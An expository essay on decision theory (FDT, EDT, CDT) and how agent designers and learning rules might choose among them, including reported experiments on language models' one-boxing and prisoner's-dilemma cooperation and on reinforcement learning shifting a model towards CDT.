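Schwarz refereed an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a blackmailer threatens to ruin a woman unless she pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and she is certain that she will never face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT she refuses, because blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. He objects that she is already being blackmailed,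 so avoiding blackmail is not one of her options.

Soares and Fallenstein's account of policies suggests the reply that a blackmailer has to predict how his target would respond to the demand, so the target should choose as if she might be part of that prediction. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its case from premises the other shares.

FDT's advice is also less extreme than it sounds. Suppose ruin would cost her $1,000,000 and the blackmailer predicts her policy correctly with probability r. If her policy is to pay, she loses $1 × r on average. If her policy is to refuse, he blackmails her by mistake with probability 1 − r, so she loses $1,000,000 × (1 − r) on average. Refusing is better only when r is above about 0.999999, so the theories give different advice only when he almost never blackmails someone who would refuse. If he makes one mistake in a thousand, FDT also recommends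 paying the dollar.

Schwarz's example about having children is harder to answer. A woman knows that having children would make her life miserable, but she believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values a life without children at 30, a life with them at 10 and never existing at 0. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her father followed FDT, and that otherwise he would have had children anyway. If FDT's output is "no children", she exists with probability 0.2, which is worth 6. If its output is "children", she certainly exists, which is worth 10. Following FDT therefore leads her to have children, which makes her miserable.

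A defender could compare this to counterfactual mugging, in which the agent also accepts a loss to follow a policy that looked good beforehand. But this woman already knows that she exists, so she would be giving up 20 for something she cannot now lose.

Schwarz also thinks the missing account of dependence may be impossible to supply. If FDT leads to one-boxing, then supposing that it leads to two-boxing means supposing something mathematically false, like supposing that there is a largest prime number. Mathematicians make such suppositions to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the opaque box is both empty and full. If the agent refuses to draw some of these conclusions, her probabilities break the usual rules, because she is certain of basic arithmetic but not of everything it implies.

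Soares and Fallenstein had raised much the same problem, and they were not sure that such questions have meaningful answers. Oesterheld notes that theorists can add the output of the shared algorithm to an ordinary causal graph as a common cause of everything that depends on it. This is the best reply for now. It is enough for Newcomb's problem, where we are told what the predictor responds to, but it does not help an agent that has to draw the graph itself.

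Schwarz suggests supposing something less drastic, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This could be true or false without contradicting mathematics, and it need not change what the woman's father did. But it need not change what a twin does either, so an agent who reasoned this way might stop cooperating with her twin.

Schwarz would also like a more general argument for FDT. Defenders of older theories can appeal to representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed they could adapt one such theorem, by James Joyce. Schwarz doubts it, partly because in Joyce's theorem an agent who supposes an act supposes that it happens. An agent who supposes that FDT's output is "refuse the blackmailer" need not suppose that she refuses, because the blackmailer would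 then probably make no demand.

Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with different goals. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, twins serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If each twin cares about the other's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to minimize their total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. She then never does worse by staying silent. Similarly, a strong sense of pride could make an agent refuse blackmail, without any theory of what depends on an algorithm's output.

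Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise in a world like ours. This may be true of people, but it is less clear for software, because anyone with the code can run it and see what it does. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether their own system will cooperate with them.

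### Several choices in a row

A designer who gives an agent a formula for making one choice must still decide how the agent should make several. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter studied agents that alternate between acting and observing. An EDT agent treats her act as evidence about the world, but the designer has to decide whether she should treat only her next act as evidence or also everything she plans to do later. Everitt and colleagues call the first version action-evidential and the second policy-evidential.

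They separate the two with a story about a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Half of all agents have it, and being ill with it is worth −10. An agent can pay a doctor 4 to remove it. If she doesn't, she is certain to meet a kitten if she is healthy and has a one in five chance if she is infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1, but 80 per cent of infected agents who meet one pet it, compared with 20 per cent of healthy ones. Under both versions of EDT, she would not pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence that she is infected.

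An action-evidential agent learns nothing about the parasite from skipping the doctor. If she skips, she estimates a 40 per cent chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten and a 60 per cent chance of meeting one and leaving it alone, after which her risk would be 1 in 21. Her expected loss is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10/21, or about 4.3, so she pays the doctor 4.

Before she has met any kitten, a policy-evidential agent also takes into account that she would not pet one. This lowers her probability of having the parasite from 50 to about 35 per cent and her expected loss to about 3.5, so she skips the doctor. But if her decision theory keeps her from petting kittens, her real risk is still 50 per cent and her lower estimate is unjustified.

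CDT has only one natural extension to sequential decisions. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting an agent's later acts by intervention gives her no extra evidence about her next observation, so CDT recommends the same thing whether she evaluates one act or a whole policy. A CDT agent sees the doctor, and would pet the kitten if she met one.

A designer who uses CDT, by contrast, has to decide which uncertainty the model treats as hidden facts, such as whether the agent is infected, and which it treats as chance events that happen later. Moving some uncertainty from the hidden facts to the later chance events doesn't change an EDT agent's choices, but it may change a CDT agent's. If no uncertainty is left in the hidden facts, the CDT agent chooses exactly as an action-evidential agent does. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for drawing this line. It matters in Newcomb's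 problem, where Kosoy's CDT agent took one box because the model had the money appear after the choice.

The designer must also decide whether the agent can rely on her own plans. Suppose she can look into the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. For a policy-evidential agent, looking and then taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000, the same as taking it without looking. But once she has looked, she will want both boxes. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still want to carry out at each step, so under both versions of EDT she refuses to look, even when looking is free. A CDT agent doesn't care whether she looks, because she will take both boxes anyway. But if she can act before the prediction, she will pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines her $2,000 for taking both.

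### What language models choose

Developers do not normally write a decision theory into a language model or train it by having it play Newcomb's problem. The model's leanings come from the text it has read, which includes many arguments about decision theory, and from training for other purposes. According to a forum post titled *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and a different group of co-authors reported in late 2024 that models with better general abilities and a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to one-box. The post also mentions a June 2025 test in which every model took one box.

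Newer models fit this pattern. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT. But a model can give the answers EDT recommends without believing in EDT. Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them. In one of these, a version of the smoking lesion, Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking. But Cooper thinks an agent who knew her own motives would smoke under either theory.

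Kundu and colleagues tested behavior as well as opinions. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent, in seven of ten tries, and stopped cooperating at higher levels.

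In their written reasoning, some models, such as GPT 5.4 mini, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice they could not influence, as under CDT. Others treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, but they also had to assume what it would do if it didn't. They usually assumed it would defect. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperating is better above 50 per cent similarity if a player who doesn't match always defects, and above 75 per cent if it always does the opposite. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, which an EDT agent would ignore if she knew where they came from.

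Training can also shift these leanings without anyone intending it. An experiment described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on games against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled a group of answers to each prompt, graded each answer by how well it did on average against the others, and reinforced the answers with above-average grades. If a share c of a large group cooperates, the grades are:

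cooperating: c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

defecting: 2c

the group as a whole: c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c = c

Defecting always gets a grade 1 point higher than cooperating, although the group does best when everyone cooperates. This is the same pattern as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, and Kimi learned to defect.

The change also affected Kimi's opinions. When the researchers asked which decision theory was correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. On 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setup to make the effect easy to produce, and they do not know how large it would be in ordinary training or how easily other training could reverse it. The training pushed Kimi towards CDT because the researchers compared answers within a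 group. If they had compared whole groups with different rates of cooperation, the more cooperative groups would have had the higher grades.

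## Can winning decide between the procedures?

A designer who cannot settle these arguments might instead pick whichever procedure wins the most. A learner already chooses between acts in roughly this way, so it seems natural to choose between decision theories by the same method. However, the method requires a way to count winnings, and the theories differ on that too.

### Starting from the winners

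In his essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky looks at which agents leave with the most money, asks what they have in common, and revises his idea of "reasonable" to fit. Most decision theorists instead start with an idea of what makes a choice reasonable and then ask how reasonable people fare. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has been right 100 times out of 100, so every one-boxer got a million dollars and every two-boxer got only a thousand. He would therefore change any rule that leads people to take both boxes. He would even give up Bayesian probability theory if its users systematically earned less than others because of their decisions.

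Winning need not be selfish, since someone who cares about other people wins by making them happy. But Yudkowsky doesn't let a theorist defend a decision rule by changing the goal. For example, two-boxers can't make their result a success by deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky's method selects a rule by its results in an imagined case, where the hundred players' winnings follow from the assumption that the predictor is accurate. The agent with the notebook might have been surprised by her averages, but anyone can work out the players' averages without observing anything. The method is therefore closer to specifying a rule in advance than to learning one, and the rule it selects depends on which problems the theorist thinks of.

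Yudkowsky published the essay *Rationality is Systematized Winning* in 2009. Systematized winning means reliably getting good results rather than getting lucky once, and the difference matters even in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred finds the opaque box full and leaves with $1,001,000. That is more than any one-boxer gets, although two-boxers are far poorer on average.

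Winning also means doing well across different situations. A rule of always leaving the visible $1,000 wins in Newcomb's problem but forfeits $1,000 for no gain when nobody has predicted anything. To compare rules across many problems, a theorist needs to know how much each problem should count.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers had been discussing a similar argument for decades, named after the question that one-boxers ask two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) states the underlying principle that if we expect people who follow one decision theory to be generally richer than people who follow another, we have some reason to favor the first theory. Both sides agree that EDT agents tend to leave Newcomb's problem richer than CDT agents.

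Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor pays people for irrational choices, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded." On this view, the money reflects how the predictor hands out prizes and isn't evidence of which choice is rational. Lewis defended CDT in a similar way. Meacham accepts that this reply is consistent but finds it unsatisfying because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational. An evidential theorist would say that a choice that reliably comes with a million dollars is the rational one.

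Judging a theory by its results would be unfair if the predictor rewarded or punished people for following that theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, imagines a demon who kills everyone who follows CDT. Their deaths would not count against CDT, just as patients' deaths would not count against a flu drug if somebody poisoned everyone who took it. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. Greene therefore thinks that causal theorists should accept that rational agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, without claiming that the predictor pays people for being irrational.

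James Joyce, a defender of CDT, gave a better reply. In his version, a psychologist offers people $1,000 and has already put $1,000,000 in the bank accounts of those he expected to refuse it. Irene refuses the $1,000 and has the million, while Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more. Rachel explains that the million was never in her account, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She admits she would like to be the type who refuses, because she would then have had Irene's options, but she still thinks she chose the best option she had.

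Isaacs and Levinstein describe this as a dispute over whom to compare. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers among people with empty boxes and among people with full ones. They do worse only when the comparison combines the two groups.

Yudkowsky answers that Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which Rachel was free to make too. He would accept her excuse if the psychologist had rewarded people for their genes. But if Rachel had refused the $1,000 with her account as it was, she would have gone home with nothing. She would have been rich only if her refusal had come with a different prediction. The theories disagree about whether she should think of her choice that way, so Irene's money doesn't settle the dispute.

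### When EDT agents end up poor

The argument from riches also causes trouble for EDT. Gibbard and Harper pointed this out with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Topper later used in his simulations. With the standard prizes and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, the average payoffs are:

taking only the large box when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

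taking both boxes when the large one is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT agents take both boxes when they can see the money, so they usually get $1,000, like CDT agents. Greene concludes that EDT agents' wealth in the original problem does not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalize.

In another example, from Frank Arntzenius, CDT agents do better than EDT agents. Meacham describes a series of ten baseball games in which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

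An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore always backs the weaker team and loses an average of $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, since its predictions don't affect the games. She bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $7.

A defender of EDT could blame these losses on the agent's inability to bind herself. If she could commit to a choice before looking into the boxes or hearing from the predictor, she would commit to taking only the large box and to betting on the Yankees. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used this kind of excuse to defend standard decision theory in other cases. Meacham shows that it would help EDT more than CDT. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent's birth, a CDT agent can't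 cause the box to be full by committing herself, so she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself.

But Meacham rejects the excuse. An agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and doing well there doesn't make up for doing badly in the original one. Even an agent who can't bind herself can avoid the losses if she follows what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory and chooses whatever she would have wanted to commit to, given her initial beliefs.

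Isaacs and Levinstein devised a case against EDT that involves no outside predictor. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails, but first they put him through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red or green, with a 90 per cent chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10 per cent chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John now sees a red light. He doesn't know which round it is, but he is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

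For 200 prisoners, half of them with coins that landed tails, the numbers would be:

| | Red lights seen by prisoners facing torture | Red lights seen by the others | Share of red lights that precede torture | Prisoners tortured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All refuse to pay | 180 | 20 | 90% | 100 |
| All pay | 189 | 29 | 86.7% | 100 |

Under EDT, John pays, because a red light is slightly less bad news if he is someone who pays. But paying prevents no torture. It only adds red lights, which makes each one a weaker sign of torture. People who ignore EDT's advice end up better off, since they keep their money and face the same risk. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein get the same percentages in a version where the two lights differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason from identical experiences.

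### Testing theories like drugs

Greene thinks decision theorists should test theories the way pharmacists test drugs. An experimenter changes one thing, holds other things fixed, and measures the effect. In Newcomb's problem, she could change the agent's act while leaving the contents of the boxes alone, and she would find that taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Or she could give agents different decision theories before the predictor examines them. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing would mostly get $1 million, and the others would mostly get $1,000.

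Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks someone who cares only about causes can still favor one-boxing when testing theories rather than acts. He calls theories that people choose for the results of having them "success-first". He tests theories because he thinks rationality should not be a handicap. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he thinks the more rational one should tend to do better.

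These are thought experiments too, and Greene sets conditions for a fair one. The agent's probabilities must match the real chances, because a one-boxer who trusts an incompetent predictor might not get rich. The agent must have unlimited time to think. And the prizes must depend on what she chooses or would choose, not on which theory she uses to choose.

The smoking lesion problem shows how Greene's test differs from comparing groups. Smokers get cancer more often, so people who abstain do better on average. But giving someone a theory that recommends abstaining would not remove her lesion; it would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking. By that test, a good theory recommends smoking here and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

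An experiment that tests theories has to start before the prediction is made, and no existing success-first theory handles this timing well. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that an agent should follow the plan that would have been best at an earlier time, but he did not say how much earlier. Edward McClennen's version applies only if the agent has actually made a resolution, so it can't help someone who first hears about the prediction when the boxes are in front of her.

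In Meacham's version, the agent goes back to the beliefs she would have with no evidence. If she reasons causally, she has to estimate how likely it is that the prediction hasn't been made yet. With a nearly perfect predictor, adopting a one-boxing rule gains her about $999,000 if the prediction hasn't been made and costs her $1,000 if it has. The rule is therefore worth adopting only if she thinks the chance that it hasn't been made is above 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone could say what probability an agent with no evidence should assign to this.

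Greene suggests that FDT might solve the problem, because an FDT agent considers what follows from the output of her decision procedure, regardless of when it happens. But if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her theory could not have influenced it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not how she decides. An FDT agent one-boxes even in this case, so defenders of FDT need an argument that goes beyond Greene's test.

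### Three ways to keep score

Comparing the two versions of Newcomb's problem makes the disagreement clearer. The predictor is again right 99 per cent of the time, and in the transparent version the agent sees that the large box is full.

| Measure | Original: one box | Original: both | Transparent: one box | Transparent: both | Theory favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of agents with this disposition who see what she sees | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | EDT |
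| Payoff with the contents held fixed | $1,000,000 or $0 | $1,001,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | CDT |
| Average payoff from adopting the rule before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 | FDT |

An EDT agent takes one box in the original version and both in the transparent one. A CDT agent takes both boxes in each version, and an FDT agent takes one box in each. Each agent does best by the measure that matches her theory.

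Without the words "who see what she sees", the average payoff of one-boxers in the transparent version would include those who found the large box empty. It would be $990,010, the same as for adopting the rule in advance, and EDT agents would look worse than one-boxers. An EDT agent can reply that she has already seen the full box, so the payoffs of people who saw an empty one don't show what she will get.

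Yudkowsky's advice to look at who leaves rich is also ambiguous. In a variation from an online debate, a predictor lets every two-boxer play but only one in 10,000 one-boxers. Suppose it never makes a mistake. Among the people who play, one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. But one-boxers average only $100 if we include those who never got to play, while two-boxers still average $1,000. The richest people are all one-boxers, yet someone choosing a rule in advance would do better on average as a two-boxer.

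Oesterheld thinks choosing a measure is probably just as hard as choosing a decision theory, and that it is fairly easy to match plausible measures with plausible theories. Isaacs and Levinstein similarly argue that EDT agents maximize evidential expected utility and CDT agents maximize causal expected utility, so each does best by its own standard.

### Looking for a neutral test

One could let the theories compete in a simulated world, as Topper did, and see which agent ends up with the most money. The result would depend on the mix of problems in that world, and neither theory determines the right mix. An EDT agent earns an average of $979,000 more than a CDT agent in each Newcomb problem and $14 less in each series of baseball bets. The EDT agent would therefore finish with more money unless there were at least about 70,000 series of bets for every Newcomb problem.

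A theory that did best in every problem would win whatever mix of problems agents faced, but there may be no such theory. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes how to take any decision theory and construct a problem in which another theory seems to do better. One response is that the agents being compared do not face equivalent problems. Skalse describes a notion of equivalence that would block the argument, but accepting it would also affect how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem.

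Our sense of who is obviously losing isn't a neutral test either. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) makes this point with a short play. Professor Causey, a causal theorist, works in a building where each electrical outlet predicts whether a passerby will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it gives the passerby a shock for touching it and a worse shock for not touching it. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shocks and plays a pleasant melody if touched. Touching is better either way, so Causey touches every outlet. He gets a shock every time, while visitors who don't touch the outlets get none.

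Professor Evidentia, an evidential theorist, is about to give a visitor a painful shock for their own good. The week before, a device predicted whether she would do it and gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia therefore expects the visitor to suffer one shock in total if she goes ahead and twenty if she refrains. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, Evidentia covers her ears. If she knew, she would see no point in giving the shock. The device would have predicted that, and the visitor would probably have suffered the twenty shocks.

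Both professors look foolish, but their problems differ only in the details, so Causey should touch the outlets if and only if Evidentia should put down the stun gun. Elga thinks that the details mislead our intuitions in at least one case, and that defenders of either theory have to explain why the opposite intuition is so tempting.

Another approach is to judge each decision rule by its own standard. In 1982 Skyrms asked when a rule would recommend adopting itself. Meacham shows that EDT does not recommend itself in the transparent Newcomb problem. Before she sees the boxes, an EDT agent expects $11,000 from continuing to follow EDT and $990,010 from following a rule that tells her to take only the full box.

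An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can do badly in a case without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so if she follows CDT, she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she had followed a rule of stopping after a hundred pieces, she would have ended up with almost 1.

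This kind of criticism is stronger than the argument from riches, because a defender can't complain that the critic used the wrong measure. But it doesn't refute either theory, because a defender can say, like Rachel, that the best rule to have and the best act to choose are different things, and that the theory being defended is only about acts. That answer is less useful to a designer, who is choosing a rule.

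In *Winning isn't enough*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) argue that no sense of "winning" gives much guidance by itself. For example, many arguments in decision theory show that people who break certain rules will sometimes choose a plan that is sure to leave them worse off than another. But agents with very different beliefs and methods can all avoid such plans, so this requirement does little to decide between them. Requiring a rule to fit our intuitions about good choices doesn't help either if we care about the consequences.

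DiGiovanni and Clifton's arguments about learning are more relevant here. Some methods come with a proof that the learner's regret will shrink towards zero, but these proofs assume she can see how well she did and has unlimited chances to try again. DiGiovanni and Clifton are AI safety researchers, and many of the outcomes they care about come too late to observe or would be impossible to reverse.

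DiGiovanni and Clifton also object to trusting a method just because it has worked well so far. Gut feeling may be good for judging character and bad for picking stocks, so someone who relies on its record needs a reason to think the new problem resembles the old ones. If her only reason is that her past judgments of resemblance turned out well, she needs another reason to trust that record. They think she eventually has to rely on principles she accepts for their own sake, such as preferring simpler hypotheses.

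They consider the reply that "do what has worked" could itself be one of these basic principles, and find it poorly motivated, because past success matters to us only as a sign of future success. The driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel also assumes that next week's traffic will be like last week's. But she can see her results every day and a few mistakes would do her little harm, so their argument is much less of a problem for her than for someone making an irreversible choice.

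A forum post called *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and claims that there is no fact about which decision theory is better. It compares the debate to arguments about the best programming language. Evidence is still relevant under this comparison, since one language can clearly be better than another for a particular job.

### What a learner's reward measures

These disputes also apply to a learner, even though she has real results to learn from. Somebody chose what her reward would count, and her learning method determines what she credits for that reward. Together, the reward and the method can build in any of the three measures.

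In Elga's play, cats that touch an outlet get a shock and learn to leave the outlets alone. They learn to do what EDT recommends, because they avoid any action that has been followed by pain.

Suppose a laboratory trains a robot to do Evidentia's job, with a different visitor each time. If its reward is minus the total number of shocks the visitor receives over both weeks, it averages about −1 when it gives the shock and −20 when it doesn't, so it learns to give the shock. If its reward counts only shocks that come after its choice, it averages −1 when it gives the shock and 0 when it doesn't, so it learns not to give it. Either way, the robot gets nearly the highest reward it can, so we can't tell from its success whether last week's shocks should have counted.

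A designer who believes in CDT could do something similar in Newcomb's problem. After each round, she could look in the opaque box and subtract its contents from the agent's winnings. One-boxing would then always score 0 and two-boxing would always score $1,000, however accurate the predictor was. The agent would learn to take both boxes and would get the highest possible score every round, even though it would usually take home only $1,000. An agent rewarded for its winnings would learn to one-box if the predictor foresaw its acts, and would end up far richer. The CDT designer would say that this agent was richer only because there was more money in its opaque boxes.

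Learners with the same reward can still differ in what they average. With transparent boxes, for example, the result depends on whether a learner compares acts or whole policies. In Isaacs and Levinstein's case, a learner that averages over red lights finds that torture follows 86.7 per cent of them when prisoners pay and 90 per cent when they don't. If its reward penalises torture heavily enough, it learns to pay. A learner that averages over the prisoners who saw red, counting each once, finds that 99 out of 118 face torture whether they pay or not, so it learns to keep the dollar.

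A high reward therefore shows that an agent is good at getting that reward. To use it as evidence for a decision theory, the designer also has to defend her choice of what to reward and how the agent assigns credit for it. Longer training can't replace that defense, because every new result depends on the same choices.

She may not need a defense that would convince every philosopher. If she wants an agent that will make as much money as possible over its working life, she has already chosen a measure and can rank learners by how much they make. She still has to test them on the kinds of problems they will face, against predictors that know as much about them as the real ones will.
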